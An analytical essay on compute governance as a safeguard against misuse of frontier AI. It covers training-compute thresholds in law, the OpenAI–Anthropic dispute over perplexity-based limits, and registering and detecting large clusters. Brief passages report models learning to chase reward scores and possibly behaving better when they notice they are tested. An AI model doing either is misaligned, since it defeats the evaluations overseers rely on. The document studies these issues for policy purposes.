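# Infrastructure isolation and compute governance as safeguards against misuse of frontier AI systems

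## The points at which misuse of a frontier model can be prevented

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models write prose and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most people use them for ordinary work, but some use them to do harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that the definition is political, since people disagree about what is harmful. They keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn, such as designing a new toxin or automating fraudulent emails.

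Governments and AI companies can use three broad kinds of safeguard. They can restrict who obtains large amounts of computing power. They can keep critical systems, such as the computers that run a waterworks, apart from AI models. And they can require audits, in which someone independent of the developer examines its claims, models or practices. These safeguards act at different stages of a misuse, so it helps to follow one from its physical beginnings to its victim.

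### From chip to target

A few firms design and manufacture specialised chips. A company buys many thousands of them and connects them in a data centre to form a cluster, so that they can work on one task. A developer uses the cluster to train a model. The developer, or anyone else who has a copy, then runs the model for users. Finally, one of those users uses the model's output against a target, such as a person, a bank or a power station.

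Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (roughly, one calculation on numbers with a decimal point). Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second.

During training, software feeds the model a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The main stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question.

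A developer who keeps the file containing a model's weights private and lets customers send requests over the internet can monitor and refuse those requests. If the developer publishes the file, the model becomes open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it and, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it, modify it "in unrestricted ways".

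Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running a single copy of it. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any training run whose size is publicly known, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures. Epoch AI puts the work at 246 million hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, which is equivalent to 100,000 of these chips running for a little over three months. The run consumed an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. By comparison, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving millions of customers at once takes far more, which is why most AI compute goes to running models.

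Each safeguard belongs to one or two of these links.

| Link | What happens there | Safeguards that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few firms design, make and sell AI chips | Export controls, location checks, limits built into the chip |
| Cluster | An owner connects thousands of chips and uses them or rents them out | Registration of large clusters, know-your-customer checks |
| Training | A developer produces the weights | Legal duties above a compute threshold, audits, prior approval |
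| Running the model | The developer, or someone else with a copy, answers requests | Refusal training, filters, gated access, closed test environments, powers to block or shut down |
| Target | A user acts on a person, an organisation or a physical system | Separation and isolation of critical systems, stronger defences generally |

A know-your-customer check requires a provider to establish who a customer is and who controls that customer. Under gated access, a developer offers a model, or one of its capabilities, only to vetted users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) pairs gated access with training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or suppresses dangerous capabilities altogether.

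Filters and gated access work only while the developer controls access to the weights. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Once a developer publishes the weights, or a thief steals them, the developer's only remaining protection is refusal training, which a user can often remove with a little further training.

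Misuse can also be prevented at steps that involve no AI. Someone who has designed a toxin with a model's help still has to make it, so the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention focus more on the chemicals than on information about them. Someone running a propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look authentic. Anderljung and Hazell regard restrictions on AI capabilities as one option among these, and one that may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. They think a restriction is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be narrowly targeted. This is a sensible test, but some compute controls will be hard to target narrowly.

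### The argument for governing compute

Why, then, would anyone start at the far end of the chain, with chips? Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, give the fullest answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most capable models need enormous amounts of compute.
2. Compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain, and the other ingredients of AI are not.
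3. Governments that act on compute therefore gain visibility, influence over allocation, and a means of enforcement.
4. Rules about the use of finished models would not be enough without this.

There is good evidence that compute is important. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing about 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Developers paid for this growth because it improved their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error at its training task (for a language model, predicting the next word) falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. But these laws predict that error much better than they predict whether a model can do a particular task. Training compute therefore gives a regulator a fair idea of a model's general ability but a poor idea of whether it can help design a pathogen.

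Larger compute clusters are easier to detect. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and clusters have grown a great deal since then. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Satellites can detect buildings of this size but not what the chips inside are doing, and a determined owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) raises a harder problem, which is that developers could arrange their hardware so that no single cluster is large enough to be regulated.

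Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and while one customer is using it, another cannot. Access to algorithms is harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method but failed because a published idea is very easy to copy.

Quantifiability is the simplest of the four properties. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each can perform per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

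In the AI chip supply chain, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips in 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with nuclear technology, where each internationally controlled dual-use good has between 6 and 59. Ownership of the finished chips is also increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

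A government could use compute governance for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what, for instance because cloud companies must report very large training jobs. Allocation means influencing who gets to build, by subsidising chips for defensive research or denying them to a rival. Enforcement means being able to act on a violation. For example, a cloud provider could refuse a large job until the customer hands over audit results.

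Sastry and colleagues also discuss more speculative ideas, such as chips that stop working when a licence expires, or training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapon locks need more than one person to open. They present these as possibilities, and they disagreed among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. A government could abuse the power to switch off compute, and they count concentration of power among the main risks of the approach.

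Sastry and colleagues argue against relying on regulation of products and their use, the approach taken in most industries, because a copy of a frontier model runs on so little hardware that no authority could find every copy, especially after a theft. Some harms also spread far beyond the place where the model runs. If a user obtains the design of a new pathogen, shutting down the account afterwards does not take back the design.

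### What the argument needs against misuse

Compute governance reaches a person who wants to write malware indirectly, since that person does not build a cluster. The government learns of a large training run and imposes duties on the developer (testing, filters, protection of the weights), and the would-be attacker then encounters the filters. For this to work, the harmful act must also require a large amount of compute. It must need either a model that only a huge training run can produce and that nobody has already released, or inference on a scale that a provider would notice.

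Sastry and colleagues think compute governance suits risks from a small number of extremely compute-intensive general models, and they say other policies must deal with the rest. Policy debate has been less careful. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to inferring that compute is a proxy for the risk of weaponisation because it is a practical bottleneck for frontier research. The objection seems right, since compute can limit frontier research without being a good measure of that risk. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer-grade hardware. Compute is a more plausible proxy for risk when only the newest models make a harm easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could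 not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

The premise also weakens over time. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month. Developers also need less compute each year for the same result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists some ways to avoid a large training run: letting a model compute for longer before it answers, training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), or fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes under 1% of the original training compute.

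Sastry and colleagues answer that although the compute needed for a given ability falls, the compute needed for the best model of the day rises, so the best models stay with a few visible developers. This answers worries about who is ahead better than it answers worries about misuse. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so three years later, when it costs a fraction as much to train, unless defences have improved. Control of compute therefore mostly delays misuse, and its value depends on what people do with the time. Sastry and colleagues conclude much the same, and want society to use the compute it can govern to build defences against what people might do with the rest.

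### Whose harm a measure was meant to stop

Discussions of AI safeguards tend to conflate three dangers: misuse by a person or group, a rival state's use of AI in its armed forces or to surveil its own citizens, and harm that a model causes unprompted and that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, and it classes "loss of control", in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, as a malfunction. The dangers can overlap, as when a government sponsors a criminal gang, but they call for different responses.

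The purpose attributed to chip export controls has shifted. In October 2022 the US government barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. Sastry and colleagues say such controls aim to slow the technological, and especially military, progress of geopolitical adversaries. Anderljung and Hazell describe the same rule as a response to what Washington considered Chinese misuse of AI, including human rights abuses. By 2026 Puri was treating US chip controls as at least partly a measure against misuse of advanced models, and judging them by how well they address fraud and sexual extortion.

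A rule with this history may serve its original purpose well and still do almost nothing to stop a fraudster. Halving the number of advanced chips in a country hampers its national AI programme, but any resident with a good laptop can still run a small downloaded model.

Customer checks have a similar history. Researchers first proposed them for cloud computing partly to close a loophole in the chip controls, since a foreign company could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, then called for such checks on foreign customers renting very large amounts of compute. Anderljung and Hazell would extend the checks to other customers who seem likely to misuse what they rent. Customer checks do little against harm that a model causes unprompted, because the customer may be legitimate.

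### Two directions of isolation

"Isolation" can similarly mean either keeping a critical system away from models or keeping a model away from the outside world.

In the first sense, the operator of a power grid or waterworks protects its operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. The operator may keep the control network physically separate, so that it shares no active equipment with other networks, or prepare to disconnect it in an emergency while keeping the service running. This protection applies equally whether an attacker uses a commercial model or an open-weight model on a private computer, and it does not depend on the developer following safety rules. However, each operator has to protect its own systems, and isolating them does not prevent other kinds of misuse, such as fraudulent phone calls.

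In the second sense, which engineers call sandboxing, a developer or tester restricts what a model can reach or change, for instance by denying it internet access or permission to alter files. Sandboxing mainly guards against harm the model causes unprompted, and it lets researchers test dangerous abilities while containing them. It does not stop someone with a copy of the weights from using the model to attack a hospital, because that person can run it without a sandbox. It does help against misuse when the developer hosts the model and can limit what it does on a customer's behalf.

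The two directions meet when an operator installs a model inside its own control system, for example to forecast demand or adjust equipment. A barrier at the edge of the network cannot protect against a model already inside it, so the operator has to decide which instruments the model may read and whether it may move a valve.

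## Compute thresholds for training runs

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set by lawmakers and measured in FLOP, above which a legal duty or restriction applies to the developer. Most of the debate is about where to set the threshold, but the legal consequences of crossing it matter at least as much. The developer may only have to file a report, so that officials know the training run is happening. It may have to meet a safety duty, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities before release, or it may be forbidden to cross the threshold at all. If the model is harmless, a reporting rule causes some unnecessary paperwork, but a ban prevents the model from being trained, so a threshold that is sensible for reporting could be far too low for a ban.

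### Counting the operations

Developers estimate the compute of pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, the hardware does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, to predict what comes next. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP.

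Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the figure Meta reported. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so N is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters.

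The developer chooses N and D before the run begins, so everyone can know in advance whether it will cross a threshold, whereas any test that needs a finished model has to wait until training ends.

### The thresholds in law

Four thresholds come up often. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) each set one that is in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set another, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lowest comes from Scher and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training. Rahman gives the figures, and the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B falls in the middle of them.

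| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What crossing it triggers | Status | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | A ban | Proposed | Over, by a factor of 38 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Safety duties | In force | Over, by a factor of 3.8 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | A report to the government | Revoked | Under, at 38% |
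| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish information and report incidents | In force | Under, at 38% |

At the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 (about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, at about $2 an hour), a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $1 million, one of 10²⁵ around $10 million and one of 10²⁶ around $100 million.

Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. Its main threshold, the best-known compute threshold, was five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Developers planning a larger run had to tell the government about it and disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to require reports from developers, including their safety test results. The Commerce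 Department proposed a quarterly reporting schedule in September 2024, but the rule was not yet final when Trump revoked the order. The government never published the reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on any of them. The reports could not have stopped misuse by themselves, but they were meant to give officials some warning of what was coming.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then evaluate the model, let testers attack it (red-teaming), report serious incidents and protect the weights. A developer may argue that its model poses no such risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the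 power to fine general-purpose developers in August 2026, while models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1-405B, have until August 2027 to comply. As of 2026, enforcement has therefore barely been tested.

California's reporting requirements for developers above its compute threshold depend on their annual revenue. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a full account of how they manage catastrophic risk, while the rest must provide a high-level report.

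Scher and colleagues would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³, and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 would all have been illegal. Such a ban would reliably prevent criminal use of a future model by stopping it from being built, but it would also prevent all legitimate use. It could not recall open-weight models that people already have.

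### Better algorithms

All of these thresholds are fixed, but training is becoming more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first appears in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ after a little over two years, and 10²⁴ after about four and a half. Epoch AI also uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to separate improvements due to extra training compute from those due to better software.

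Sastry and colleagues replied that the best models keep needing more compute, but even these models may fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. OpenAI's GPT-5 also seems to have been below the threshold, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

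Vladimir Nesov noted on LessWrong that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. That would matter legally because California's law applies partly to companies. The California Department of Technology's website defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model over the threshold. One such run is therefore enough to make a company a frontier developer, even if its other models stay below the threshold.

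A company that never does a very large training run would avoid a per-run compute threshold, and it may become practical to compete this way. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could in future remain at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. His view therefore weakens the case for thresholds on individual runs much more than the case for measures aimed at a company's total stock of chips.

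The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, and Anthropic has called since June 2026 for one of 10²⁵ for large developers. California has a procedure for this. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes an annual review meant to deal with "scope creep", the danger that cheaper computing would push more models over 10²⁶ and bring small companies under the law. A year later, the more pressing danger is that leading models are falling below the threshold. The state's technology department must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

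Some lawmakers would set thresholds by spending instead of compute. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold. A spending threshold spares small firms and uses figures that investors and accountants already track. But computation gets cheaper each year and algorithms improve, so the most capable model that fits under a fixed dollar limit improves even faster than the most capable one under a fixed FLOP limit.

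### Compute that the count leaves out

Pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Critics of thresholds often raise this point, which is a stronger objection to some rules than to others.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. The formula C = 6ND does not cover this training, partly because it leaves out the FLOP used to generate the attempts. The laws do count this compute. Orrick explains that California's total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and the preamble to the EU Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A developer therefore cannot legally avoid the thresholds by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but the regulator can no longer calculate the total from two numbers and has to rely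 more on the developer's own records.

Distillation is a bigger gap in compute thresholds. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model on them. The smaller model solved 73% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same small model, it solved 47%. A count of the small model's training compute includes the fine-tuning, and perhaps the compute used to generate the examples, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher model. The teacher may have crossed a threshold and undergone every test the law requires, but the student model inherits much of its skill without having to undergo those tests.

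Training thresholds do not count inference compute, although a model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the European Act, the American order and Britain's emerging rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute. He imagines an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at inference. The hundredfold reduction is his illustration and nobody has measured it, but extra inference can surely replace some training. Adding inference to the training total would be a difficult fix, because the amount depends on what users do after release. A provider can see heavy use on its own servers, but not when an open-weight model runs on private hardware.

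Ansari also cites Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, who goes further and argues that training compute has no stable relationship to risk. If she is right, moving the threshold or counting compute more carefully will not help much.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Thresholds are best defended as a first filter, which means accepting most of these objections. On this view, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold picks out a few models for more intensive scrutiny, early and with little effort, and should not be treated as the point where a model becomes dangerous. What happens to those models then depends on evaluations of their dangerous abilities. Ansari takes roughly this position, calling thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that cannot regulate what happens after training.

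Using compute thresholds as a filter to select models for testing is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm is tolerable if it leads only to a round of tests. This reply does not defend a ban, which leaves no later stage at which to correct the mistake. It is also a weaker reply to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because the models they miss are never tested.

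How much this matters depends on which kind of model first develops a dangerous ability. If only the largest models can help a novice with some step towards a weapon, the first such model will exceed the threshold, the tests will reveal the problem, and society will have a year or two to prepare before smaller models catch up. The threshold gives no warning if the ability first appears in a small model built for one purpose.

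Biology supplies a real case. In 2024 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo, a model trained on DNA in much the way that language models are trained on text. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion letters of genetic sequence:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

Training Evo took about one eight-thousandth of the compute in California's threshold and would cost around $12,000 at Grok 4's rates. Its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. The work was legitimate and may lead to treatments for resistant infections, but it also shows that a model can gain a significant biological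 ability with very little compute.

Evo 2 falls below the European and Californian thresholds, and training it with more compute might not bring it under either rule. The EU rule applies to general-purpose models, and California's definition requires training on a broad data set, so a model trained only on DNA arguably falls outside both at any size. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10²³ for biological models, which Evo 2 exceeds by a wide margin and the original Evo does not reach. When Trump revoked the order, the United States lost the only one of the four rules adapted to biological models.

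A lower threshold for biological models, such as 10²² FLOP, would also catch the original Evo. But it would catch many university projects that cost about as much as a used car, and training compute would be a poor guide to which of them were dangerous. The training data matters more. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from Evo's training data as a precaution, and adding them back would barely change the FLOP count. A rule triggered by training on the genomes of dangerous viruses would target the risk better, though officials would find it harder to check. The argument that compute thresholds work as a filter therefore mostly fails for specialised models. It is stronger for general models, provided someone keeps the threshold up to date and developers do not hide training runs by spreading them across many small sites.

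### The dispute over perplexity

If improving algorithms make compute a poor guide, an alternative is to measure what the training achieved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Suppose a text has T tokens, and the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T. Its loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it guessed at random among four options for each token. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity is measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so it can serve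 as an early warning, and it reflects improvements from better methods as well as from more chips.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. This is a voluntary form of the ban described above that lifts when a condition is met. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity (the loss) falls to about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's scale. The company's best unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February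 2026, seven times faster than before. If that rate held, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range within about three months.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, brought the idea of limits to a wider public in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

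Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Here Kaplan could use OpenAI's own numbers, which 机器之心 sets out alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

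| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a clearly more capable model. The same problem appears in three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which have identical losses but scores that climb from 130 to 140.5. This seems to be a serious defect, since the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger than many gaps between generations.

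Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. Customers never see pretraining loss, so a developer could make small changes that worsen it without making the finished product worse. A company that wanted to look worse on a broad test of ability, however, would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor would have a fair chance of catching the lie.

Third, Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies to apply reinforcement learning more intensively to smaller models, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward teaches a model to chase scores. He cites automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which the larger ones misbehaved less. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the best at noticing that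 it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason.

Other critics had already found a more basic problem, that the two companies' numbers are not comparable. Anthropic is not necessarily far ahead just because its best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has a loss of 0.761. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the result also depends on the training data, though he still thinks every laboratory should publish its figures because the trend within one company is informative. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove the tokenization problem, but the text would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. OpenAI measured its models on its private code, which outsiders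 cannot use.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability scores of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using all four is more sensible than relying on any single number, although companies would have more to argue about when only one measurement crosses its threshold.

Both proposals aim chiefly at AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control, and neither company offers its metric as a defence against criminals. Either metric would be a poor defence, because a limit on the best new models leaves existing ones in circulation, and a developer outside the agreement could release the weights of a model just below the limit. A scale based on computer code or general benchmarks would also not measure how well a model like Evo predicts DNA. An evaluator would have to test such a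 model on biology to find out whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

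## Registering large clusters, and whether they can be hidden

A threshold on training compute works only if officials find out about the runs that cross it. Most developers will report their own runs, but one who wants to avoid the rules will not. If officials know where the large clusters are, they can at least ask each owner what the chips are doing. Cluster registration therefore requires anyone who owns a cluster above a certain size to tell an authority where it is, which chips it contains and how they are connected.

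Registration applies to hardware, so its threshold is set in FLOP per second instead of the total FLOP used for a training threshold. An owner has to register a large cluster even if it is idle or used only to answer customers' questions. The largest training run a cluster could do equals its top speed multiplied by the running time and by the share of that speed it achieves in practice. For example, a cluster with a top speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed, needs 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

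### From 100,000 chips to 16

Those two figures come from Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report large training runs and any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second and internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, noted that the order did not specify the precision of these operations, and a chip can do more of them per second on shorter numbers. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 chips would reach the threshold. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which lowers the count to about 50,000.

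If computing capacity was measured at 16-bit precision, the rule covered almost no clusters. According to Epoch AI, no single site had 100,000 H100-equivalents until xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis reached that level in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order four months later.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a level about 6,000 times lower, at 16 H100-equivalents. Their draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, aims to stop anyone from building AI far more intelligent than humans. They treat protection against misuse as a side benefit. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. Beyond registration, the chips would have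 to be in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

They chose 16 H100s partly by working backwards from their limits on training. At 8-bit precision and half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban would begin. A lower threshold would be safer but even harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would have to register. Other proposals fall in between. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one that would require licences for clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) and another that would start at 10¹⁷ (about 100).

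### How to find a data centre

The very largest clusters are almost impossible to hide, which would make their registration easier to enforce. In November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 by 2028. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

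The researchers behind these figures start with company announcements, news reports and permits, then look for the site in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers also use the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power capacity, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. About 80% of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

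The method also works outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

Satellite images can help check what owners declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and activity on the ground. But the images can't show who is renting the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that they are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates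 that its catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI compute (with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%), and sites below 100 megawatts are especially likely to be missing.

Sales records fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is ten times the executive order's threshold. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they may not appear in any formal record (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

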